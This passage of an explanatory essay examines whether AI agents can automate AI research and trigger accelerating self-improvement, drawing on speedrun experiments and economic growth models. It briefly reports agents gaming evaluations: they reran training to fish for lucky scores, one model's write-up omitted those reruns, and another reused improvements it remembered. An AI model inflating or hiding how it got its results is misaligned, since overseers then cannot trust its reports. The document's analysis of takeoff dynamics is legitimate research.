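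GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 found no improvements that held up when METR retested them. GPT-5.5 made training about 1% faster and Opus 4.8 made it about 1.5% faster, which gave them expenditure horizons of $2,300 and $3,300. The speedrun's maintainer judged that only about half of GPT-5.5's gain and 60% of Opus 4.8's was worth keeping. Some of the other changes were brittle tricks, such as freezing part of the model just before it reached the target.

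The horizons are much less certain than the gains. Opus 4.8's horizon falls to $120 if a 1% gain costs people $1,000 instead of $2,500, and rises to $14,400 if it costs them $10,000. METR probably underestimated the human cost, because one contestant also spent about 500 hours over the year thinking and talking about ideas. The agents' spending was inefficient, with 70 to 90% of it going to experiments, but METR doubts that cheaper experiments would have raised the maximum gain much.

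Agents can also improve their results on this test by recalling known improvements instead of finding new ones. When METR started some runs from a 2024 record, Opus 4.7 applied improvements it remembered from later records, so METR didn't count those runs as evidence.

### Picking the low apples

Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, compare an AI agent to a robot that picks apples quickly but can't reach the top of the tree. A person picks more slowly but can reach every apple. If the apples are possible improvements, the share still left on the tree is:

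share left = h × e^(−px − qy) + (1 − h) × e^(−qy)

Here h is the share of improvements that agents can find, x is the money spent on agents, and y is the money spent on people. The rates p and q measure how quickly agents and people, respectively, find the remaining improvements. The first half of the formula covers improvements that both can find, and the second half covers those that only people can find.

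Suppose the agent can reach 30% of the improvements and searches ten times as fast per dollar as a person (p = 0.5 and q = 0.05 per $1,000). The table shows what each would find working alone.

| Budget | Found by the agent | Found by a person |
|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | 12% | 5% |
| $2,000 | 19% | 10% |
| $4,000 | 26% | 18% |
| $7,000 | 29% | 30% |
| $20,000 | 30% | 63% |

The agent's expenditure horizon is about $6,900. But a laboratory that can use both should switch to people after spending only $2,700 on the agent, because each further dollar then yields more improvement if spent on people. A second agent of the same kind adds little, since it can find only the same improvements. Cunningham and Shetty therefore say that two agents are not as good as two people, even though one agent can be as good as one person.

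Other experiments show a similar pattern. In March 2026 the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy let an agent work for about two days on *autoresearch*, a small training program. The agent tried around 700 changes and found about 20 that helped, which together cut the time to reach GPT-2's level by about 11%. Karpathy had missed all of them but did not consider them groundbreaking. SkyPilot later used the same program, and its agent also made most of its progress early on.

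The ceiling is uncertain, because Cunningham and Shetty estimate in one place that agents in March 2026 could make improvements worth about a week of professional work, and in another about a month. The model leaves out people who use agents as assistants, and human discoveries that put new improvements within an agent's reach, so a laboratory that combines people and agents well could do better than the model predicts.

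### When a fast start looks like lasting acceleration

In the example above, the agent finds 12% of all the improvements with its first $1,000, but it never gets past 30%. If it had kept up its initial pace, it would have found all of them for about $8,500.

A whole laboratory could make the same mistake. A better model can find improvements that the last one couldn't, so progress speeds up for a while. Once the new model has found them, people go on making progress at the same proportional rate as before. If new models arrive every few months, these bursts merge and look like a lasting rise in the speed of research.

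This makes the doubling that METR measured at Anthropic harder to interpret. According to Mowshowitz, the baseline is March 2024 to October 2025, and Anthropic has introduced several models since then. Lorica adds that METR thinks factors other than AI assistance probably mattered more in late 2025, so AI's part of the speed-up is still quite new. Cotra argues that Anthropic has already crossed its safety policy's threshold for "dramatic" acceleration, which is twice the fastest sustained pace from before AI contributed much. A series of bursts could cross that threshold just as a lasting speed-up would.

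Scores on optimisation tests should be interpreted with similar care. Code that nobody has optimised has many easy improvements, and Anthropic warns that the 52-fold speed-up its model achieved on training code depends heavily on how much room for improvement the starting code left.

Still, a series of bursts can sustain itself if each one makes the next bigger. Suppose a new model's reach is ten points higher than the last one's, which makes another 8% of all possible improvements available. If every 1% of improvements raises the next model's reach by 1.5 points, the next rise is 12 points, and progress accelerates. If only 5% become available because improvements are sparser at that height, the next rise is 7.5 points, and the bursts shrink. In Cunningham and Shetty's model, recursive self-improvement therefore depends on how many fairly simple improvements remain at each height.

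### Larger budgets, with and without human ideas

METR's agents had at most $10,000 each. Two other experiments gave agents more time on a separate track of the speedrun. Contestants on this track try to reach the target in as few training steps as possible, and may change only the optimiser (the rule for updating the weights), its schedule and a few settings.

The AI company Prime Intellect let GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 work on this track for two weeks, ending in May (*Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun*, 2026). The agents did about 10,000 training runs, which took 14,000 hours on H200 chips. Opus 4.7 got down to 2,930 steps and GPT-5.5 to 2,950, both beating the human record of 2,990.

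But the agents relied heavily on human ideas. They could read other contestants' submissions, and they were good at combining and tuning published methods. When the researchers required every idea to be new, neither agent improved on the baseline. Later, people overtook the agents' best results, so the researchers restarted the agents with access to the latest human methods. Opus 4.7's best result then improved from 3,040 steps to 2,930. Its methods included Contra-Muon, which it had found only because an earlier restart led it to check for new submissions.

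The agents weren't fully autonomous either. The researchers intervened about 100 times, mostly to check on progress. Opus 4.7 often concluded that it had run out of options and waited for instructions. GPT-5.5 kept going but sometimes spent hours adjusting the same few settings.

In August, Prime Intellect's *Measuring Autonomous AI Research* reported a harder test, in which 18 models made 153 runs, each with eight H200 chips and no internet access. The agents started from a method that needed 3,290 steps, and the human record by then was 2,600. The table shows how much of that gap some of the models closed.

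| Model | Gap closed after one day | Gap closed by the end | Length of run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 41% | 82% | 8.7 days |
| Claude Opus 5 | 36% | 54% | 2.9 days |
| Kimi K3 | 24% | 52% | 3.6 days |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 16% | 39% | 3.0 days |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 19% | 36% | 6.1 days |
| GPT-5.5 | 8% | 8% | 1.1 days |

Today's AI research agents kept finding improvements as their budgets grew, but more slowly. Fable 5 saved 280 steps on its first day and another 284 over roughly the next week. These figures don't show that it had reached a limit.

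GPT-5.5 did far worse in August than in May, when it could read human submissions. Its August run was also much shorter, so the lack of human ideas explains only part of the difference. Prime Intellect extended only the most promising of several runs, so the table shows roughly the best each model can do. Two runs of the same model typically differed by about 54 steps after a day, which is more than the final gap between Opus 5 and Kimi K3.

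None of the runs produced a fundamentally new method. Almost every model found the same winning ideas, but the stronger models got more out of them by running better experiments. Weaker models rejected an idea after one bad result, or blamed it for failures caused by their own coding errors. Stronger models repeated borderline tests and returned to rejected ideas when the rest of the method had changed. When changing one thing at a time stopped helping Fable 5, it tried pairs of changes that made results worse separately but improved them together. Careful experiments can therefore improve the best result an agent can reach, even if its ideas are ordinary.

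### Open-ended research

The speedrun gives agents a single number to improve and a working method to start from. Researchers often have neither, and agents do worse on tests closer to ordinary research.

Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, describe a test in which the research group Epoch AI asked GPT-5.6 Sol and Fable 5 to invent a training method as good as one from a recent paper that the agents had never seen. In the paper's method, a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. Each agent had 3,000 GPU-hours. Sol's method achieved at most 35% of the human method's gain, and it made training much slower. After Epoch AI adjusted for the slowdown and excluded gains from repeated runs, 15% remained. Fable 5's method produced no gain.

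Both models inflated their results by repeating nearly identical training runs until chance produced a good score. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", while Sol's write-up didn't mention them. A larger budget makes this worse, because an agent with more runs gets more lucky scores, and someone has to check which gains are real.

Besides lacking ideas, the agents had trouble reproducing a known method. GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1, which came out before Epoch AI had finished, seemed to remember the paper. Astra got the highest score by partly rebuilding the published method, but still fell short of the original. Fable 5 couldn't match the paper even when Epoch AI gave it the text. This is only one task, and the human method may have been unusually good, since Epoch AI chose one that had already succeeded.

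*AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* describes a similar test from July 2026. Researchers gave agents the central questions of two unpublished papers, six days, and thousands of dollars' worth of computing. The agents did all the engineering without help, but the papers' original authors rejected both results. In November, Radar Digital's *FrontierML* reported that five models fell short of the target on a set of 25 research problems. The models had 12 hours and had to design their own experiments and measures of success.

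In all these tests, agents work alone. Inside AI companies, people still set the priorities and judge which ideas and results to pursue, according to AISI's *Technical primer* of November 2026. An agent that can't finish a project by itself may still save a researcher most of the work.

### Are the models getting better at judging what to try?

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) offers the strongest evidence on the other side. It measured how well models choose experiments and learn from the results. On eight AI research problems, each model could only describe experiments, which a fixed coding agent then ran. Twenty-four human experts worked under the same rules. Each model and expert had 40 hours on one H100 chip.

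The main measure compares how much computing a model and the best expert on each problem need to reach the same score. Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient as the experts (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37) and cost about a thirtieth as much. Among the best models, this efficiency has doubled every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before that.

The final scores show no such acceleration. Relative to the experts' scores, they have doubled about every 14.6 months since 2023. In the apple-picking model, this would mean that agents are quickly getting faster at picking but only slowly getting taller. The same pattern could also arise without any ceiling. If an agent's score rises by one point each time its computing doubles, an agent that becomes twice as efficient finishes only one point higher, so efficiency could grow exponentially while scores rose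 steadily.

Newer models also keep finding improvements for longer. In the last 10 of their 40 hours, only 21% of GPT-5's runs found a further improvement, compared with 43% of Fable 5.1's. If there were a fixed ceiling, we would expect newer models to stop improving sooner.

Jaffe and Sherburn also looked for new ideas. An AI judge classified 540 of the models' final submissions and found none with a component that wasn't already in the literature, but it found none among the experts' submissions either. Most people also combined known methods, so a lack of inventions over 40 hours of computing doesn't show that models are less original than people.

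The problems favour AI in one respect, because they have clear, quick scores. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method on four of them, Opus 5's efficiency fell from 1.12 times the experts' to 0.54 times. The experts could still see their scores, which put the model at a disadvantage. With only four problems, the drop could also be due to chance. Models were also worse than the best experts at telling a real improvement from a lucky run.

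To test how well models choose research problems, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026), in *TASTE*, asked them which of two proposals for AI safety research was better. Fable 5 agreed with experienced researchers 60% of the time, while the estimate for human experts was 77%. Guessing would score 50%, and with only 92 pairs Fable 5's result is barely distinguishable from that. In Anthropic's test, an intermediate case, models picked the next step in a project that someone had already chosen. They usually did better than researchers who had gone off course, but seldom improved on good decisions.

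Anthropic argues that this matters less than it seems, because ideas as important as the Transformer arrive years apart and most progress in between comes from scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it. The speedrun partly supports this argument, since inventions produced only a small share of its gains. But someone had to invent the imported methods too, and agents that only combine existing ideas would eventually run short of ideas to combine.

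### A fixed ceiling or a rising one?

The evidence suggests that the ceiling rises as models improve. In April 2026 Cunningham and Shetty quoted the mathematician Terence Tao, who compared AI tools to machines that can jump two metres, enough to clear only the lowest walls. Tao thought that after the next big advance in models, "a few more will be breached". Five months later OpenAI's agents solved the Navier–Stokes problem. In the speedrun, the older models METR tested found nothing and the newer ones found a little. In August, Fable 5 closed most of the gap to the human record on the speedrun's optimiser track.

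A rising ceiling isn't enough for self-sustaining acceleration, though. Fable 5 is better than its predecessors partly because people did more research and its developer used more chips. None of these experiments shows how much of the rise came from improvements that earlier models found.

A better experiment would give successive models the same starting code, no internet access and enough money for each one's progress to level off. The problem should depend on ideas that appeared after every model's training cutoff, because otherwise a newer model might do better only because its training data included more papers. If the highest achievable score is fixed, all the models will level off near the same score. If newer models level off at higher scores but by shrinking amounts, that would point to a slowdown even if each one set a record.

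A laboratory could measure the feedback by training two versions of its next model with the same chips and data. One would use only methods that people had found, and the other would also use methods that agents had found on their own. Comparing how far the two models get on the same research problem would show how much the agents had raised the limit of what their successor could achieve.

A laboratory could also keep using one model for six months to see whether research stays twice as fast throughout. If the pace fell back towards its old level, the model would have run out of improvements it could find.

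## Do improvements get harder to find faster than AI gets better at finding them?

When a laboratory gives its agents a better model, they can find improvements that the old model missed, but each one they find leaves harder ones behind. Whether self-improvement accelerates depends on which effect is stronger. Growth economists compare the two with a standard equation, shown here without its constant:

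dA/dt = R^λ × A^(1−β)

A is the quality of AI software, measured by how much research it can do on a given stock of chips, and R is research effort. The parallelisation exponent λ reflects how much extra effort helps, and idea difficulty β reflects how quickly further improvements get harder to find. Dividing both sides by A gives the proportional growth rate:

growth rate = R^λ / A^β

If research effort stays the same, growth slows as the software improves. With β at 0.5, each doubling of A lowers the growth rate by 29%.

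Full automation changes this because better software can do more research. When A doubles, the same chips can do twice as much research, so R doubles too. Replacing R with A gives a growth rate of A^(λ−β), so each doubling takes 2^(β−λ) times as long as the last. Progress accelerates if λ is greater than β, that is, if the returns to research, r = λ/β, exceed 1.

Suppose λ is 0.6 and β is 0.5, so r is 1.2. Each doubling then takes 93% as long as the last. If the first takes a month, infinitely many fit into about 15 months. If λ is 0.4 instead, r is 0.8 and each doubling takes 7% longer than the last, so progress slows gradually. The first ten doublings, which make the software about a thousand times better, take 7.5 months when r is 1.2 and 14 months when r is 0.8.

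Physical limits rule out endless doublings, since no software could make a pocket calculator think like a scientist. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025) estimates how much room for improvement is left. A person's lifetime of learning takes roughly 10²⁴ calculations, while training the first AI that can replace AI researchers might take 10²⁸. Matching the efficiency of human learning would make training about 10,000 times more efficient. Better data and learning methods might make it another 10,000 to ten billion times more efficient, though Forethought says this involves a lot of guesswork.

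In Forethought's simulation, r falls by the same amount each time training efficiency doubles, and it reaches zero when efficiency reaches its limit. If r starts at 1.2 and training can become 10¹¹ times more efficient, r drops below 1 after efficiency has improved only about seventyfold. Progress then slows, although most of the possible improvement remains.

### The usual penalty for parallel work is already in r

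Researchers estimate r from past growth. If software has improved at a steady rate, R^λ must have grown exactly as fast as A^β, so:

r = λ/β = growth rate of software / growth rate of research effort

An estimate of r already includes the ordinary penalty for parallel work, because it is based on past software progress, and past researchers also duplicated one another's work and waited for one another's results. If extra researchers helped very little, ideas must have been getting harder to find only slowly, or software would have improved more slowly than it did. Someone who accepts an r of 1.2 and then argues that duplicated work will prevent an explosion is therefore counting that penalty twice.

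Even with the same r, a bigger penalty slows the take-off. If r stays at 1.2 and λ falls from 0.6 to 0.3, each doubling takes 97% as long as the last instead of 93%. The whole series of doublings then takes 29 times as long as the first one, instead of 15 times. The first doubling also takes longer, because the new AI workforce speeds up research by less. Suppose that software now doubles every six months and that automation multiplies research effort by a thousand. With λ at 0.6, research speeds up 63-fold and the theoretical explosion takes about six weeks. With λ at 0.3, research speeds up eightfold and the explosion takes 22 months. Both are fast take-offs, but the slower one would leave much more time to react.

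The estimate is misleading if λ falls as the workforce grows. The number of staff at leading AI companies has roughly doubled or tripled each year, which is little evidence of what happens when a laboratory suddenly has a million agents. If λ was 0.6 in the past and falls to 0.4 at that size, while β stays at 0.5, r falls from 1.2 to 0.8 and the acceleration never starts. Amdahl's law implies such a fall in λ, which would also happen if every agent read every other agent's work.

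Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, also separates how fast progress is from whether it amplifies itself. The paper defines a reproduction number for improvements, much like the one for an infectious disease:

reproduction number = (gain in research productivity × share that survives) / rise in difficulty

Improvements multiply if this number is above 1. In Burtsev's basic model, extra researchers or chips speed up progress without changing the number. So fast progress doesn't prove that improvements are multiplying, and a laboratory's number could rise above 1 before anyone noticed progress speeding up.

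Burtsev's formula also shows how losses could stop the acceleration. Suppose a 1% improvement in software could make research 0.6% more productive but makes the next improvements 0.5% harder to find. The reproduction number is then 0.6/0.5, or 1.2. If failed tests and poor handoffs mean that only 80% of each gain reaches the next generation of AI, the number falls to 0.96 and improvements die out. This loss grows as the AI improves, unlike the loss from agents wasting a fixed share of their work, because when only part of each percentage gain gets through, research falls further and further behind what the AI could do.

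Laboratories also learn from one another, which could have the opposite effect. Suppose two similar laboratories each have a reproduction number of 0.7 on their own, and each gains another 0.4 from the other's improvements. Together their number is 1.1, so progress can amplify itself across the industry even though it could not do so within either laboratory alone.

### What past progress suggests

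Ideas do get harder to find. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom et al., 2020, cited in Cunningham et al.) shows that industries from agriculture to semiconductors have needed more and more research to keep growing at the same rate. So β is above zero, but r can still be well above 1. Forethought points out that the cost of computing has halved about seven times for each doubling of cumulative research spending, which is an r of about 7.

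The best data on AI software come from image recognition, where training efficiency doubled about every nine months between 2012 and 2022. Epoch AI compared this with the growth in the number of researchers and got a central estimate of 1.4 for r, with a 90% range of 0.8 to 2.4. Similar estimates for other kinds of software range from 0.8 for computer chess to 3.5 for programs that solve logic puzzles. For language models, Ho and Whitfill measured research effort by counting published papers and got about 1.9.

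Forethought adjusts the image-recognition figure in five steps, partly because the researchers behind it had more chips every year:

| Reason for the adjustment | r afterwards |
|---|---|
| Starting point: image recognition | 1.4 |
| More efficient training also produces more capable models | 2.8 |
| Better tools, prompts and fine-tuning add further gains | 4 |
| The chips available for experiments stop growing | 3 |
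| Researchers can no longer pick easy improvements at each new scale of hardware | 1.7 |
| Further progress by 2030 uses up some of the easier ideas | 1.2 |

The adjustments affect the estimate of r more than the data do. Without the two upward adjustments, r would be about 0.4, and without the three downward ones, it would be about 4. The upward adjustments are hard to check because they require deciding how many extra copies of a model are worth as much as making it more capable. Forethought estimated this from small machine-learning experiments, which suggest a factor of about 1.7, and from studies of human productivity, which suggest about 2.5.

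Forethought ran its simulation with values of r from 0.4 to 3.6. In about 60% of runs, AI made at least three years of progress, at the pace of recent years, in one year. In about 20%, it made at least ten years of progress in one year. Getting from GPT-2 to ChatGPT took three years.

The first result doesn't depend much on acceleration. Forethought assumes that full automation immediately makes software improve 2 to 32 times as fast, with a median of eight. It attributes half of recent AI progress to software, so at the median, AI progress jumps to four times its recent pace on the first day, even with no new chips. Progress could then slow somewhat and still fit three years' worth into one year. The simulation also can't show whether r is above 1, because Forethought chose a range for r that already makes this about 58% likely.

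### Counting compute as an input

Ho and Whitfill think these estimates overstate how much researchers contribute. AI companies have been buying chips as well as hiring researchers, and compute makes up about two-thirds of their research spending. If spending reflects how much each input contributes, researchers account for only a third of the growth in research effort. If the supply of chips were fixed, only that third would keep growing, so r would be a third as large. The estimate for language models would then fall from 1.9 to 0.6.

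Company data give an even lower estimate of r. Ho and Whitfill estimate that OpenAI's staff grew about 2.3-fold a year and its compute spending about 3.7-fold. Weighted by cost, total research effort grew about 3.2-fold a year, while training efficiency grew about threefold. That makes r just under 1 if staff and chips both keep growing, and about 0.3 if only the AI workforce grows.

Dividing by three assumes an elasticity of substitution between labour and compute of exactly 1. The reduction is too large if labour can replace compute more easily than that, and too small if less easily. The company estimates of r may also be too low because they leave out academic research, which companies draw on. Academic research has probably grown more slowly than company research, so including it would lower the growth rate of research effort and raise r.

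Ho and Whitfill's figure also leaves out much of the value of more capable models. If Forethought's two upward adjustments are right, they would raise the 0.6 figure to 1.8. The two sides therefore disagree about how much past progress came from chips and how much more research a cleverer AI can do than a larger number of less clever AIs.

### Is the loop strong enough today?

Cunningham and colleagues ask whether AI already improves research enough to sustain acceleration, even though people still do much of the work. Their condition is that three numbers multiply to more than 1:

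return to research × gain in research effort per point × 6.5 > 1

The points are on the Epoch Capabilities Index. The 6.5 comes from past models and means that doubling training compute, or the efficiency of the algorithms, adds about 4.5 points. Cunningham and colleagues put the return to research at 1, because each year algorithms have become about three times as efficient while staff and chips have each roughly tripled. Together, the two figures give their threshold of about 15% more research effort per point.

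They compare this with the experience of Anthropic's staff. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out with Claude Code in February 2025. If AI tools were useless then and make staff four times as productive now, their productivity has risen by an average of 9% per point, which is too little to sustain acceleration.

The threshold is very sensitive to the pace of algorithmic progress. The table applies the same formula to other estimates that Cunningham and colleagues cite:

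| Gain in algorithmic efficiency per year | What the estimate covers | Research gain needed per point |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5-fold | Main stage of training, small models | 42% |
| 2.5-fold | Main stage of training, frontier scale | 18% |
| 3-fold | Main stage of training, their choice | 15% |
| 3.5-fold | All software improvements | 13% |
| 10-fold | All software improvements | 7% |

With the highest estimate, a gain of 9% would be enough. But the assumption that research effort triples each year is out of date. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute going to coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months. If total effort is more than tripling each year, the return to research is lower and the gain needed is larger.

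The 9% gain per point could also be too high or too low. Anthropic's fourfold figure is probably too high, and it measures only staff productivity. If staff account for a third of research effort, the gain falls to about 3% per point. But the 9% is an average over 16 points, which hides any recent rise. If the whole fourfold gain had come with the last eight points, each would have been worth over 15%. Cunningham and colleagues don't rule out self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

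Forecasters in August 2025 thought a large acceleration unlikely. In a METR study cited by Cunningham and colleagues, the median expert gave a 20% chance that the growth of effective compute, which combines computing power with the efficiency of algorithms, would triple by 2029. Forecasters with strong track records put the chance at 8%. Both groups answered before coding agents became as useful as they are now.

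### More agents or more capable agents?

The standard equation treats a large enough number of weak researchers as equal to a strong one. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, objects that this implies enough first-year computing students could do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. Tadepalli therefore divides AI progress into *capability*, the share of research tasks that AI can do, and *efficiency*, the amount of work AI does per unit of computing on those tasks.

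Neither is enough by itself. If AI gets more efficient but can't do new tasks, the remaining human tasks hold research back. If AI learns new tasks but doesn't get more efficient, a fixed stock of chips has to cover more kinds of work without doing any more of it in total. An explosion therefore requires both of these returns to exceed 1:

efficiency return = growth rate of efficiency / growth rate of research effort

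capability return = rate at which the human share of tasks shrinks / ((1 − ε) × growth rate of research effort)

Here ε measures how easily one research task can replace another. If ε is zero and AI can do 90% of the tasks, unlimited computing power makes research at most ten times as fast, as in Amdahl's law. With Tadepalli's central value of 0.61, the maximum rises to about 370 times, because people can concentrate on the tasks AI can't do and the laboratory can partly make up for a shortage of those by doing more of the others.

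Tadepalli's central estimate of the capability return is 3.45, well above the threshold. It relies on METR's *time horizon*, which is how long a skilled person needs for tasks that a model has a 50% chance of completing. Since 2023 this horizon has doubled about every 131 days, and Tadepalli attributes 46% of its growth to software. Given how METR's tasks vary in length, each doubling lets AI do about 60% of the work that previously only people could do.

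That 60% comes from 15 tasks that take people more than four hours, the longest of which takes 18.5 hours. Real research projects can last months and may contain far more long tasks than METR's collection. Including tasks of more than one hour reduces the figure to about 30%, but the capability return is still about 1.4 if the other inputs keep their central values.

The efficiency return is much closer to the threshold, at 1.07. Tadepalli estimates that AI becomes about 2.5 times as efficient each year while research staff grow about 2.4-fold. The efficiency figure is a weighted average of four estimates, which would give very different returns if used alone. The fall in the computing needed to answer science questions would give 1.4, progress in training language models 1.2, and progress in image recognition 1.1. The fourth estimate, which counts only improvements that help small models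 as much as large ones, would give 0.1.

Tadepalli then drew 200,000 random combinations of the inputs, each from its plausible range. Both returns exceeded 1 in 49% of draws. In another 37%, AI learned new tasks fast enough but didn't become efficient fast enough. Learning the true rate of efficiency progress would remove 45% of the uncertainty about the result, while learning all the other inputs together would remove 24%. None of the draws in the slowest fifth for efficiency progress led to an explosion, compared with 85% of those in the fastest fifth.

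Tadepalli warns that 49% isn't the probability of an explosion. When the central estimate is almost exactly at the threshold, roughly half the draws fall on each side, however good or bad the data are. The model also leaves out experimental compute, which may be the most important bottleneck. Using Ho and Whitfill's growth rate for research effort, which includes compute, lowers the efficiency return from 1.07 to 0.8.

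### Why the estimates differ

The calculations describe different stages of automation and treat chips differently:

| | AI's role in research | Compute for experiments | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cunningham and colleagues | Helps human researchers | Counts as an input | 9% gain per point, 15% needed |
| Forethought | Does all the research | Counts as an input, fixed | r of about 1.2, with a range of 0.4 to 3.6 |
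| Tadepalli | Does a growing share of tasks | Left out | Explosion in 49% of draws |

The results can therefore all be right. A fourfold gain for staff may be too weak to sustain acceleration while people still do much of the work, but the same loop may become strong enough once AI does nearly everything. Tadepalli's condition describes where past trends would eventually lead, so it doesn't require the loop to be strong enough in 2026. Forethought assumes full automation and examines what follows.

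All three calculations also rely on overlapping estimates of how fast algorithms have improved, so their similar results, with r somewhere near 1, are weaker support than three independent measurements would be. None of them uses data from a laboratory in which AI supplied most of the research.

### If the stock of chips grows too

AI companies would keep buying chips during a take-off, using the extra money that better AI earns. AI could also help design better chips. Davidson, Halperin and colleagues model these links across the whole economy in *Supercharging AI into explosive growth*. They find that AI would have to do only 13% of the tasks in every sector for growth to become explosive, and only 8% to double the economy's long-run growth rate.

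Chip research matters most because its returns have been so high. Automating a task in chip research contributes about ten times as much to explosive growth as automating one in the production of ordinary goods and services. In one illustrative calculation, fully automating software research and a small part of everything else leads to theoretically infinite output within six years.

These thresholds are low partly because, in the model, the tasks left to people never become a bottleneck. Davidson and colleagues believe such bottlenecks are important, but they also show that AI could overcome them by taking on new tasks quickly enough. Cunningham and colleagues leave these economic links out of their calculation, partly because those links take effect more slowly than software improvements. Factories take years to build, so growth in the chip supply could sustain a take-off but would do less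 to start one within months.

### How much does the threshold matter?

Most of the central estimates are so close to 1 that small changes in the data could move them above or below it. That makes it hard to predict whether progress will accelerate, but the answer also matters less for the first few years. Davidson and colleagues note that when the loop is barely strong enough for explosive growth, output may take many decades to explode.

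Suppose that λ is 0.6 and that software first takes a month to double after full automation. A thousandfold improvement then takes about nine months if r is 1.07, Tadepalli's central estimate for efficiency, and about eleven months if r is 0.95. Both are fast take-offs, even though progress accelerates in the first case and slows down in the second. If the first doubling takes six months instead, the same improvement takes almost four and a half years even with r at 1.07. When r is this close to 1, the speed of a take-off depends much more on how much AI speeds up research when it first takes over than on whether progress accelerates afterwards.

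## What if only so many agents can usefully work at once, and could faster or smarter ones make up for it?

How much AI speeds up research when it first takes over depends partly on how many agents a laboratory can use productively. The growth equation sets no limit on that number. With λ at 0.6, it implies that about 74 million times today's research effort would produce a year's progress in ten minutes. Probably nobody believes this, but forecasts that rely on the equation apply it to workforces far larger than any on record.

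Trammell corrects for this by adding *parallelisation technology*, the tools and methods that let people or agents divide up research, work on it at the same time and combine the results. Progress then depends on whichever is scarcer:

useful research effort = min(R, P)

R is the research effort a laboratory has, and P is the most it can use with its current tools. If a laboratory has a million agents but can coordinate only 10,000, the other 990,000 add nothing. In practice, extra agents would probably become less useful gradually.

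Amdahl's law also implies a cap, but that cap is fixed, while Trammell's rises as tools improve. The simulator in Trammell's robot-factory example would raise it, and Anthropic's agent teams raise it by letting one project use more chips at the same time. But developing these tools takes research, which has its own cap.

### Three ways the cap could move

Trammell distinguishes three cases. If parallelisation technology improves at least as fast as research effort grows, the usual forecast of an explosion holds. If it improves more slowly, but still faster than the technology the research is meant to improve, an explosion still happens but takes longer. If it improves only fast enough to sustain ordinary exponential growth, automation can make progress faster without making it accelerate indefinitely.

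A simplified version, which is not Trammell's own model, puts numbers on these cases. Let the cap grow as A^φ, where A is the quality of AI software. If φ is 0.5, for example, software that is four times as good lets a laboratory use twice as much research effort. Once the cap holds research back, the growth equation becomes:

growth rate = A^(φλ − β)

Progress accelerates only if φ is greater than β/λ. With λ at 0.6 and β at 0.5, φ has to exceed 0.83. The table assumes that the cap limits research from the start and that the first doubling of software quality takes a month.

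| φ | Each doubling, compared with the last | Time for the first ten doublings |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7% shorter | 7.5 months |
| 0.9 | 3% shorter | 9 months |
| 0.83 | about the same | 10 months |
| 0.7 | 6% longer | 13 months |
| 0.5 | 15% longer | 20 months |
| 0 (the cap never rises) | 41% longer | 75 months |

The condition for acceleration can be written as φ × r > 1, so a cap makes the existing estimates of r harder to rely on. φ has to exceed only 0.33 if r is 3, but 0.93 if r is 1.07, Tadepalli's central estimate for efficiency. In the second case, a cap that rises only slightly more slowly than research effort would stop the acceleration.

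The cap has less effect on the first thousandfold improvement, which takes 13 months with φ at 0.7. Progress slows throughout those months, but this is still a fast take-off. The improvement would take many years only if the cap barely rose.

### Where the cap starts

The table's one-month first doubling is generous if the laboratory already has far more agents than it can use. With a million agents and a cap of 10,000, research runs about 16 times (100^0.6) slower than the usual equation predicts, so that doubling takes about 16 months. Even with φ at 0.9, the first ten doublings would take nearly 12 years.

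The cap could also start well above the number of agents. Trammell thinks the switch from human to AI researchers could raise the cap a great deal in one jump, because AI researchers can share much more than people can.

Suppose the jump leaves the cap a hundred times higher than the laboratory needs at first, and φ is only 0.5. Research effort grows faster than the cap but reaches it only when the software is 10,000 times better. With r at 1.2 and a first doubling of one month, the laboratory reaches that point in about nine months. A cap that rules out lasting acceleration could therefore take effect too late to prevent a fast take-off.

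### Why nobody knows how fast the cap rises

Trammell thinks that, in the past, a lack of researchers usually held back technology more than a lack of ways to use them did. If so, past research was usually below its cap, and data from it contain little information about where the cap is or how fast it moves.

The data could still rule out an explosion from self-improvement on fixed chips. If AI software has improved more slowly than research effort has grown, there won't be one in Trammell's model either. If software has improved faster, an explosion is possible but also depends on the cap.

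Methods for dividing research among many workers would have to improve much faster than before to keep up with growth in the number of AI researchers. According to *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), the world's research effort grows by less than 5% a year, while AI systems' total capacity for cognitive work is growing more than 500 times as fast as that of humans. The number of staff at leading AI companies has grown much faster than 5% a year, but not nearly as fast as the AI workforce could.

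There are signs that the cap can rise quickly. Cursor started with twenty agents that slowed one another down and later had hundreds working on one project. OpenAI then put 10,000 on a single problem. But neither company measured how much the additional agents contributed or compared the rise in the cap with the improvement in its software, and estimating φ requires both.

Historical data may also understate how productive large AI workforces would be. When a field grows quickly, salaries rise and companies hire less able people, so spending grows faster than useful work. But the thousandth copy of a model is as able as the first. This supports a higher λ for AI than for people, though copies of one model may repeat one another's ideas more often.

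Forethought's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) raises a more general difficulty. Whether growth explodes depends on returns over the whole range of future AI systems, but a laboratory can measure only the part of that range it has already covered. A measured return above 1 is therefore evidence for an explosion but doesn't confirm one, and an explosion is still possible if the measured return is below 1.

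### Running fewer agents faster

A laboratory that can't use more agents could try to make each one faster. An agent that thinks a hundred times as fast as a person does the work of a hundred people without having to coordinate with 99 colleagues. If N agents each work at s times human speed, and experiments keep up, the formula for the speed of research becomes:

speed of research = s × N^λ

The table compares ways of using chips that can support 10,000 agents at human speed. Speeds are relative to one agent at human speed.

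| Agents | Speed of each | λ = 0.7 | λ = 0.4 | Amdahl's law (σ = 0.05) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1 | 630 | 40 | 20 |
| 1,000 | 10 | 1,260 | 160 | 200 |
| 100 | 100 | 2,500 | 630 | 1,700 |
| 10 | 1,000 | 5,000 | 2,500 | 6,900 |

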